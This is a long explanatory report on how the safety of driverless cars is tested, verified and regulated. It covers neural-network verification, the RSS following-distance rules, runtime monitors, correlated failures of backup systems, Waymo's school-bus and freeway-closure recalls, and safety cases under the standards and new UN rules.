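One way to decide when to stop testing is to measure how much of the program's code the tests have run. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests on the planning software in the open-source version of Baidu's Apollo. They found 520 cases of dangerous behaviour and traced them to 15 causes. They patched four of these causes, and the problems they caused disappeared. But the tests covered only 63% of the possible outcomes of decisions in the code. Even 100% coverage would not be enough, because a line of code that works at one driving speed can fail at another. The measure is weaker still for a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever its input.

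For the fixed scenarios, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one test would also pass similar ones. The harder the test, the smaller the range of situations it covers. They add tests until these ranges give the required confidence, which was 95% for Autoware. The result depends mostly on the assumption. Without it, if the 36 cut-in tests were random draws, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails fewer than about 8% of cut-ins.

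A tester also needs to know whether the tests resemble real traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into 32 categories, such as heavy traffic on a city road on a clear night. Its method adds up the differences between each category's share of the tests and its estimated share of real driving, then halves the total. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Because field data are limited, the method gives a range instead of a single number.

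In the example of 1,600 artificial scenarios, the mismatch between the test set and the field data was below 0.5%, even though the test set deliberately included extra bad weather and darkness. However, the field data seem to have been the test set's own counts, which would make a close match almost inevitable. Comparing the test set with the assumed traffic gives a mismatch of about 11%. Extra storms help to find failures, so a mismatch is not necessarily a fault, but the tester has to weight the results before using them to estimate a crash rate.

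Test failures can also be used to estimate how often new causes will appear. If 5 of 500 failures each have a cause that has appeared only once, a standard statistical method estimates that about 5 in 500, or 1%, of further failures will have a new cause. The estimate holds only while the tests come from the same source. Tests in a simulator without floods could bring it down to zero even if the first heavy rain on real roads would cause a new kind of failure.

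## Why can the software not simply be proved safe?

Nobody can prove driving software safe, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and nobody knows how to write "never miss a pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a certain following distance leaves a car enough room to stop. But those proofs depend on assumptions about sensors and other drivers that only real-world evidence can support.

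### What a proof establishes

To prove something about a controller, an engineer writes a mathematical model of it, a range of permitted inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The proof shows that no permitted input violates the property, whereas statistical testing always leaves some cases untried. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. If a permitted input does violate the property, the verifier can often find it. Such an input is called a counterexample.

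A proof does not cover inputs outside the permitted range or differences between the model and the real system. It also shows only that the software satisfies the stated property, which may not fully describe the required behaviour. For example, a car that never moves satisfies "never hit anything while moving".

### Bounding a tiny network

Suppose a steering network has one input, x, which is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right). It has two neurons, a and b, and its output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees:

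a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Each neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, as neurons in many larger networks do. The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

A fast verifier bounds each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane at once. The verifier can tighten the bound by considering positive and negative values of x separately. When x is positive, b is 0, and when x is negative, a is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

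Splitting makes the problem hard. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases because rough bounds often show that a neuron stays on (or off) across the whole range.

No known method avoids the exponential growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode logic puzzles. Each network has a single layer of neurons between its input and output. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

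### What current tools can prove

Verification of realistic networks has improved quickly. One standard test uses networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

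The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the networks closest to cars and infrastructure, and on the largest network, were:

| What the network does | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controls a car's cruising speed | 34 | 16 | 0 |
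| Predicts how to run a power grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies photographs (138 million weights) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects objects in small images | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The power-grid questions are about whether the network's outputs stay within limits, such as the most power a line can carry, when demand differs slightly from a known case. This is encouraging for infrastructure because engineers can often express these limits as numbers.

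The results for images are limited, because the object detector takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels, or 2,704 pixels in all. A one-megapixel camera produces about 370 times as many, and a driverless car combines images from several cameras over time, often with lidar and radar data. Driving companies seldom publish the size of their networks, but some openly published driving models have several billion weights. Size is not the only difficulty, because no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which have fewer than 2 million weights each.

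The verifiers make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from 8 of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Another tool reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image networks. The winner could prove only 123, but nobody found a counterexample to show that the other tool was wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

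Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. On the cruise-control network, the winner reported proofs for 34 of 50 cases and two other tools each found counterexamples for 17, so at least one case had both a proof and a counterexample. The rules penalised no tool, presumably because the violation was small enough to come from rounding.

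### Describing a pedestrian in pixels

A much faster verifier would still need a property to prove. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, somebody would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, including images of people in wheelchairs, in costumes or half hidden by a van. A rule that sorted every possible image correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

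Researchers therefore usually prove a much weaker property, called local robustness. They take an image that a person has already labelled and prove that no small change to it alters the network's classification. In several of the competition's tests, each pixel may change by one brightness level out of 255. At dusk, a pixel might fall from 200 to 100, a hundred times the allowed change. If the pedestrian takes one step, pixels along their outline switch from coat to background. The proof also covers only versions of the original image, not images of other people or streets.

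Proofs about physical changes can be just as narrow. In one indoor test, the only change allowed is a slight camera movement. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Training a network to withstand larger changes to an image tends to make it less accurate, and provable consistency would not be worth having in a car that missed more pedestrians as a result. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks with the same design. The first, trained for changes of 2 brightness levels, classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and 66% were proven to be classified correctly under any permitted change. For the second, trained for changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

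Another approach lets the engineer write the property in metres. One network generates a road image from a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The winning tool settled 20 of 21 such cases, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. Even if it had settled all 21, the results would apply only to images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 × 64 pixels. Their relevance to real driving depends on whether those images resemble real roads.

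### Parts that work separately

Engineers could try to prove each part of the software correct and then combine the proofs, but this works only if other parts guarantee whatever each part assumes. Suppose they prove that perception places every detected car within 1 metre of its true position, and that the planner avoids collisions if positions are accurate to half a metre. Both proofs are correct, but together they do not show that the car is safe, because perception's error may be larger than the planner assumes. Assumptions about timing must also match. A planner proved safe with data 0.1 seconds old may not be safe with data 0.3 seconds old.

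Unwritten assumptions are harder to catch. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests of a self-driving golf cart built partly from off-the-shelf components. The team used a simulator mainly to test the control algorithm, and several faults appeared only later, in the laboratory. The estimated distance to an object sometimes jumped from one image to the next, so the cart received a brake command although the object was far enough away. A single brake command made the cart stop completely before it could accelerate again, which its documentation did not mention. Neither problem was in the control algorithm, so a proof about that algorithm would have missed both.

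End-to-end models remove the boundary between perception and planning, and with it this kind of mismatch. But engineers can then no longer specify separately what perception must guarantee. They have to specify how steering should depend on pixels, which is even harder than writing a property about detecting pedestrians. They might still prove that the steering angle never changes too fast, but a simple limiter on the steering could ensure that without a proof about the network. Readable outputs, such as an object list, help only if the steering depends on them, because a jointly trained network could list a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the road were empty.

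### A proof about following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the Israeli company Mobileye, avoids the pixel problem by starting from positions and speeds. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS partly because test miles would otherwise have to be counted again from zero after every change to the planning software. The rules express common sense as formulas. For example, a car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must take care where its view is limited.

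The rule about following gives the shortest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car behind might accelerate during it. After that, the car behind brakes at b or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than B. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

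Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The car behind accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4, while the car in front brakes at 8. Before it starts braking, the car behind covers 10 + 0.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop, while the car in front needs 20²/16 = 25. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

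The proof works by repeating one step. The car starts at a safe distance from the one in front. When the gap shrinks to d, the car must respond as the formula requires, and even in the worst case both cars stop without touching. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the car behind stops and may not set off until it does. The car therefore drives on only from a safe distance, so the same argument applies again and it never hits the one in front, however long it drives.

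*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original rules were not written in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions. This makes an error in that part of the mathematics unlikely, but does not make its assumptions more realistic.

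### What the proof takes for granted

The formula assumes that the other driver brakes no harder than B. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case, the car behind would then hit it at about 6 metres per second, or 14 mph. Setting B higher gives more protection, but at the extreme the car behind would have to stay 68 metres back, as if anything in front could stop instantly.

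A gap of 43 metres is more than two seconds of driving, and in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into it. If the car behind could be relied on to brake as hard as the car in front, at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. Mathematics alone can't settle the choice between 14 metres and 43, because it depends on tyres, weather and how much risk people will accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values.

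Another limitation of RSS is that it guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will not be responsible for a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everybody followed them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this guarantee as a relationship between what the car may assume and what it must ensure. No planner can rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS assigns responsibility fairly, but it is less help to people who are hit when someone else breaks the rules.

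RSS lets the planner ignore the possibility that somebody behind a parked car will jump into the road, because otherwise it could hardly drive past parked cars. A car that complies with RSS could therefore still hit a child who runs out between vehicles, which is how a child was hit in Santa Monica. Stricter assumptions outside schools would help, but only if an engineer thinks to include them.

The proof also assumes that the car perceives positions and speeds correctly. If the car overestimates a 38-metre gap by 5 metres, it will be too close even though the formula shows that it is safe. If the car fails to detect the vehicle in front, the planner cannot apply the formula to it.

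### A simple checker for a complex driver

Even if nobody can verify the main driving software, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that overrides the software's unsafe actions. Local controls in some cooling plants work in a similar way. For each action the driving software proposes, the monitor might calculate whether the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by braking alone. The monitor allows the action if so and brakes if not. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the braking routine, which can be small enough to verify.

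The monitor has to brake while the car can still stop in time, which in the example above means at 43 metres. A monitor that waited until 30 metres would avoid many needless interventions, but in the worst case it would brake too late.

False alarms are a serious problem because monitors check so often. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. In a fleet of 3,600 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this happens about 1,300 times a day, often with somebody close behind.

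Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the golf cart should react only after several brake signals in a row. Waiting for two more checks would take 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. The wait would filter out brief glitches but not a false reading that persists, such as a reflection from a metal sign.

A monitor can also miss what the main system misses. If it takes its object list from the same perception software, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the software has missed. A separate sensor is better but can also fail. The golf cart had a lidar monitor partly to catch obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes failed to detect such an obstacle or measured its distance badly, and the cart braked much later than it should have according to the lidar's log.

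The hardest case is when no safe fallback exists. If a load falls off a lorry 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so the monitor can only reduce the damage. On a freeway without a shoulder, stopping may be as dangerous as carrying on.

A proof that each device followed its rule would not have prevented the solar inverters in California from switching off together, and apparently would not have prevented Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan from stopping together.

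### Why backups fail together

A backup system, like a second brake circuit, can reduce the risk from unproven software if it fails independently of the first system. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together only once in 100 million times. But identical copies share their design mistakes, so their failures are not independent. Bloomfield and colleagues note that in the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were not diverse.

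Engineers therefore have different teams build different versions, but the versions still fail together too often. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise two sets of results. In a NASA-funded experiment from the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write software for the same missile-detection task. Van der Meulen and Revilla used programs from a competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, using two different programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100. In the example above, both programs would then fail together between once in 100,000 and once in a million times, which is 100 to 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent.

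The likely reason is that some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, and each of two detectors misses 10% of them but nobody else. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, so independence predicts that both will miss one in a million. In fact, both miss 10% × 10% × 1%, or one in 10,000. In general, if θ is the chance that a detector misses a given case, and the two detectors find the same cases hard,

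P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much harder some cases are than others. It is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in this model separate teams would do worse than independence predicts even if they shared no code.

The safety argument for RSS also depends on how independent sensing failures are. Its designers want fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours, and propose to achieve this with a majority vote among three sensing systems. If each system has a chance p of missing a danger, and the same chance of seeing one that isn't there, the vote goes wrong with a probability of at most 6cp², where c is the largest factor by which any two systems' joint failures exceed the rate expected if they were independent. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, this limit is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target. With c at 100, it is 60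 in a billion.

This scheme is attractive because engineers can test each system separately on about 100,000 hours of data instead of testing the whole on a billion. But separate tests cannot measure c. Measuring it directly would require counting joint failures, which are so rare that engineers would need about as much data as the scheme was meant to save.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because the sensors work differently. Bad weather, for instance, affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects can fool radar but not cameras. These differences are a better reason to expect independence than having two teams write software for the same camera. But they don't help with a child behind a van, whom all the sensors may miss.

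Engineers also have to decide what happens when systems disagree. If a car has two systems and brakes when either one reports a danger, it will miss fewer dangers but brake needlessly more often. If it waits for both, the reverse is true. A third system lets the car follow the majority, but it adds more equipment and another set of possible faults.

Retraining can undo diversity that engineers have already checked. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of computer traffic, then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had got right before, nearly half of its remaining errors. A car's camera network might likewise improve on average but fail in the very cases where it had been making up for the lidar's errors, and engineers who looked only at the accuracy figure would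 approve the update.

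## Can a company find its fleet's faults, and do the fixes work?

A company can usually find faults that make its cars crash, brake hard or request remote help, but it can easily miss driving errors that cause none of these. Software fixes are easy to send over the air, but they don't always work. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a fix in November 2025, and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another fix in June 2026.

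### What a car records and what a company can keep

As an illustration, suppose a car has ten cameras, each taking ten two-megapixel colour images a second. At three bytes per pixel, they produce 600 megabytes a second. Compression might reduce this to 12 megabytes a second, or 432 gigabytes in a ten-hour day, not counting lidar or radar data. Uploading one day's recording at 20 megabits a second would take 48 hours. A fleet of 3,600 such cars would record 36,000 hours of driving a day, far more than staff could watch.

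Operators publish little about what data they keep. Each car can keep a compact log of its position, object list and planned path, and save full sensor data only for selected moments. On-board triggers can select these moments by detecting a collision, hard braking, a long stop or a request to remote assistance. If the car holds the last minute or so of data in memory, it can also save what happened before the trigger.

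These triggers are poor at catching a car that drives smoothly past a school bus or along a coned-off lane, because nothing in its behaviour looks unusual. Engineers can instead search the logs for a described situation, such as "moving within 20 metres of a stopped school bus". But if the perception software did not recognise the bus, it will not be in the object list, and the search will miss the event.

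Outside records help a company find its fleet's faults because they do not depend on the cars' own perception. A company could compare its cars' positions with a road authority's schedule of closures, which requires no video. In Austin, the outside record came from cameras on school buses, which filmed Waymo's cars going past.

### Four events among 4,000 alarms

When a fault is rare, even a good detector raises far more false alarms than real ones. At 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's current pace, a fault that occurs once per million miles happens 4 times a week. A detector that raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles raises 4,000 a week, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff need about 333 hours a week, or about eight people working full time, for a single fault.

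A second filter that removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real events would leave about 44 recordings, which staff could review in under four hours. However, engineers need examples of a fault to build a filter that accurate, and they have none for a fault nobody suspects yet.

Small weekly counts also make it hard to notice that a fault has become more common. If an update doubled the rate from 4 events a week to 8, the company might dismiss the increase as chance, because a fault that still averaged 4 would produce 8 or more in about one week in 20.

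### From a recording to a cause

Once engineers have a recording, they still need to work out what went wrong. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tried to automate part of this work for Volvo's driverless mining trucks, which can produce gigabytes of data in a few minutes of driving. Investigations of these trucks often start with a brief field report that gets the time wrong by several minutes and sometimes includes a suggested cause.

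The system first searches the logs for the last normal moment and the first error. Conventional software then picks out unusual signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several more language models look for causes separately, each using a different method. Only one receives the cause suggested in the report, so a wrong guess cannot mislead the rest. The system ranks a possible cause higher if several models arrive at it independently.

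The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents whose fixes were already known. Its top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single language model with the same tools. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single model. With so few incidents, all from one company's software, the difference of two could easily be chance.

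Finding the right file was also easier than explaining the fault. One human expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, but the other did so in only 4. The timelines may be more useful, since both experts thought they at least narrowed the search to the right area in 8 cases. The main limitation for a robotaxi company is that the system starts only after somebody reports a problem.

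### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo's cars automatically move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, this behaviour caused no trouble around school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while the red lights were still flashing.

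Waymo says its own monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an Atlanta incident that the media reported and that led NHTSA to investigate, so these may be the same event. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

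The Austin school district had meanwhile counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November giving assurances about its software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in one Austin incident, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

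But the violations continued, and the district had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one that the November fix could not have prevented. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus's signals were on. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

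On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the software fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that draws on NHTSA's filing.

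The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it, because the period before it was so short. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 20 in the 30 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, from 1.5 to 0.67. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Still, a successful fix should have nearly eliminated the violations that came from this cause, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later ones.

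Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo's claim, if accurate, suggests a real improvement in Austin, where cameras on the buses had caught the earlier violations. The evidence is limited, though, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

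### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has restricted its cars' freeway driving several times in 2026 because they drove into closed lanes or construction zones.

| Incidents | What Waymo did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars identify and respond to closures | 7 cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May |
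| 7 near San Francisco, 18 May | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software by 29 June | 8 incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| 8 between 1 October and 6 November | Reduced its cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November | 3 more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| 3 on 9 November | Stopped driverless freeway rides in every city | No final remedy by the end of November |

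The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger in one of the May incidents said his car sped up as it approached the construction lights, while police chased it. Waymo told NHTSA that the update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also expanded the role of remote assistance for cases where a car still drove into a construction zone.

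According to the filing, the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) puts the gradual return of freeway rides in late July. Both dates could be right if the cars drove without passengers at first.

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after three of them entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame and another tried to get past a police roadblock in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the changes made after May.

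Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, covering all 4,488 driverless vehicles, including those with its newer, sixth-generation system. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation. Waymo said that its cars entered the closed lanes in unusual circumstances and that there were no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company described this recall and another it filed that day as standard steps in its approach to safety. "Unusual" fairly describes any single incident, but it is less accurate for a problem that had already led to a recall in June.

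### Why a repair can leave the problem in place

Engineers tend to repair the cases they have seen. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp, while near San Francisco they crossed from the next lane between cones. A person would call both driving into roadworks, but a car that has learned to recognise a closed ramp may still miss a row of cones. Better information about planned closures also helps little when a crew puts the cones somewhere other than planned.

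Repairs and other updates can also disrupt behaviour that used to work. The August 2025 release changed the prediction software and caused an error in an older feature that Waymo had not meant to change. Tests of each part alone could easily have missed this error. A simulated encounter with a school bus could also have missed it if the simulation ended once the car had stopped, because the error came after that.

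The June 2026 repair carried a similar risk because it gave construction zones more priority over other hazards. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to entering a coned-off lane and 15 to passing close to debris, so the car enters the lane to avoid the debris. Raising the first penalty to 20 corrects this, but a road worker may wave traffic into the coned-off lane, and a car that stays out could end up stopped in fast traffic.

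### How many clean encounters an update needs

Before releasing an update, developers can run it on recordings of past encounters and in simulation. They can then install it on a few cars and compare those cars with the rest of the fleet. The comparison catches common faults quickly but not rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a tenth of it gets an update that doubles the rate of a fault from one to two per million miles. The expected number of events in that tenth rises only from 0.4 to 0.8 a week, and there is a 45% chance of seeing none in the first week.

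Testing the situation itself is more direct. A company needs about 3/0.001 = 3,000 encounters with no violations to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars break a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. This is the same zero-failure rule that gives 275 million miles without a death. If there is one violation, the company needs about 4,700 encounters in total.

If a fleet meets 400 stopped school buses a week (an illustrative figure), it takes seven and a half weeks to reach 3,000 encounters. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said on 5 December 2025 that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The last car had received the November fix 18 days earlier. In that time, the fleet would have met about 1,000 buses at the illustrative rate. Even if no car had passed a bus illegally, this would have shown only that the fleet's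 rate of illegal passes was below about 3 in 1,000.

Releasing the fix early was still sensible, because the old software was causing violations every week. But the company needs to treat the first months on the road as part of the test. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, this fleet would make one illegal pass every two and a half weeks, and they would become more frequent as the fleet grows. The count also has to start again, at least partly, whenever a later update changes how the car behaves near buses.

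### Keeping cars away from the hazard

Until a repair is finished, a company can narrow the operating domain so that its cars encounter the hazard less often or not at all. This is quick and does not require engineers to understand the cause. Waymo initially did this for the flood recall.

Such a restriction works best when its boundary is easy to identify. A car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo's step on 6 November was much weaker. Wilkins calls it a software update, but its stated purpose was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that it kept cars away from closures instead of making them better at recognising closures. That works only for closures the company knows about, and three of the eleven incidents in the recall happened on 9 November.

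The restriction was not enough to prevent those three incidents, but it may still have helped. At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, there would have been about 0.65 in three days. Three is clearly more, but incidents tend to cluster because every car that reaches the same cones may make the same mistake. If all three cars entered the same closure, the three incidents amount to a single failure.

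Restrictions by time of day are also easy to enforce. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were being picked up and dropped off, but Waymo declined to suspend service. If it had kept its cars off the road at those times, the car that passed a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January would presumably not have been there. Waymo would have given up some morning and afternoon rides, which seems a small loss until it had better evidence that the fix worked.

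Avoiding freeways probably inconveniences riders more, because many trips become longer or impossible. The remaining trips, though, take place on the city streets where Waymo's safety record is strongest. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep collecting examples of closed lanes.

California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, according to Kelety. If the test cars encountered 50 closed lanes a week, again an illustrative figure, they would need 60 weeks to complete 3,000 encounters without a failure. The state will probably have to accept fewer encounters on the road and rely more on simulation and track tests, or keep the cars off its freeways for more than a year.

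## What must be shown before and after deployment?

The evidence a company must show before it removes the human driver depends on where the car will drive. US federal law does not require advance approval of driving software, but California does. The European Union requires an authority to review the company's evidence first, and China's new national standard will require the same from July 2027. After deployment, regulators in all these places rely heavily on the company to notice and report its own problems.

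Regulators increasingly want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Building a small safety case

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that its cars behave properly around school buses. It claims that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters (all numbers here are illustrative). It argues that the car recognises the bus, stops, and contacts remote assistance if it cannot tell whether the red lights are flashing. As evidence, the company offers 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation, which is enough under the zero-failure rule to support the claim with 95% confidence.

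A reviewer then notices that the simulator always gave the car the right answer when it asked for help. If a car asks in 1 encounter out of 20, and staff wrongly answer that the bus's lights are off in 1 case out of 50, staff errors alone cause a violation in 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000 of encounters, so even perfect software would fail to meet the claim. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after staff gave it a wrong answer of this kind.

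Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The 3,000 encounters are still evidence about the software, but they no longer support the claim, which is about the whole system. To repair the argument, the company could test its staff on recorded queries. If they answered 600 without a mistake, their error rate would probably be below 1 in 200, and staff errors would account for at most 1 violation in 4,000 encounters. Or the company could make the car stay where it is whenever its own cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the staff answer. The reviewer would then look for another doubt, such as whether the simulated buses ever had dirty or broken lights.

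The safety case for a whole car contains many claims like this one. Reviewers have no formula for deciding when to stop looking for doubts, so the quality of a safety case depends on how well they challenge it.

### What the industry's standards ask for

Four technical standards cover much of what goes into a safety case for a driverless car:

- ISO 26262 asks engineers to identify the dangers that faulty electronics could cause, rate them, and apply stricter safeguards to the worse ones.
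- ISO 21448 asks them to find and reduce dangers that arise when everything works as designed.
- ISO/PAS 8800 asks for evidence that components based on machine learning are safe enough, including evidence about the data used to train and test them.
- UL 4600, an American standard, asks for a complete safety case and lists topics that it must address or give reasons for leaving out.

None of the four sets a maximum crash rate, and companies can generally ignore them unless a regulator or customer insists. They are more useful as checklists of what can go wrong than as proof that a particular car is safe.

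### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They cover cars with Level 3 automation or above, including some in which a human must be ready to take over.

The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but it is vague. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to define such a driver, as long as they explain their choice. No single approach would be presumed better. The choice can matter a lot, as it did when Xiao and colleagues compared three models of a careful driver.

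A company also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for controlling risk throughout the life of the product. These cover, for example, who can approve a software release and what happens when an employee reports a hazard. An authority audits the procedures as well as the car, which makes sense because the software keeps changing and an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. Good procedures may catch a bad update like the one in August 2025 that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses.

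Manufacturers must also provide a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and regulators audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. People will probably disagree about which conditions are foreseeable. A flooded road in Texas plainly is, but a police officer who disappears behind a lorry while giving an instruction is less obviously so.

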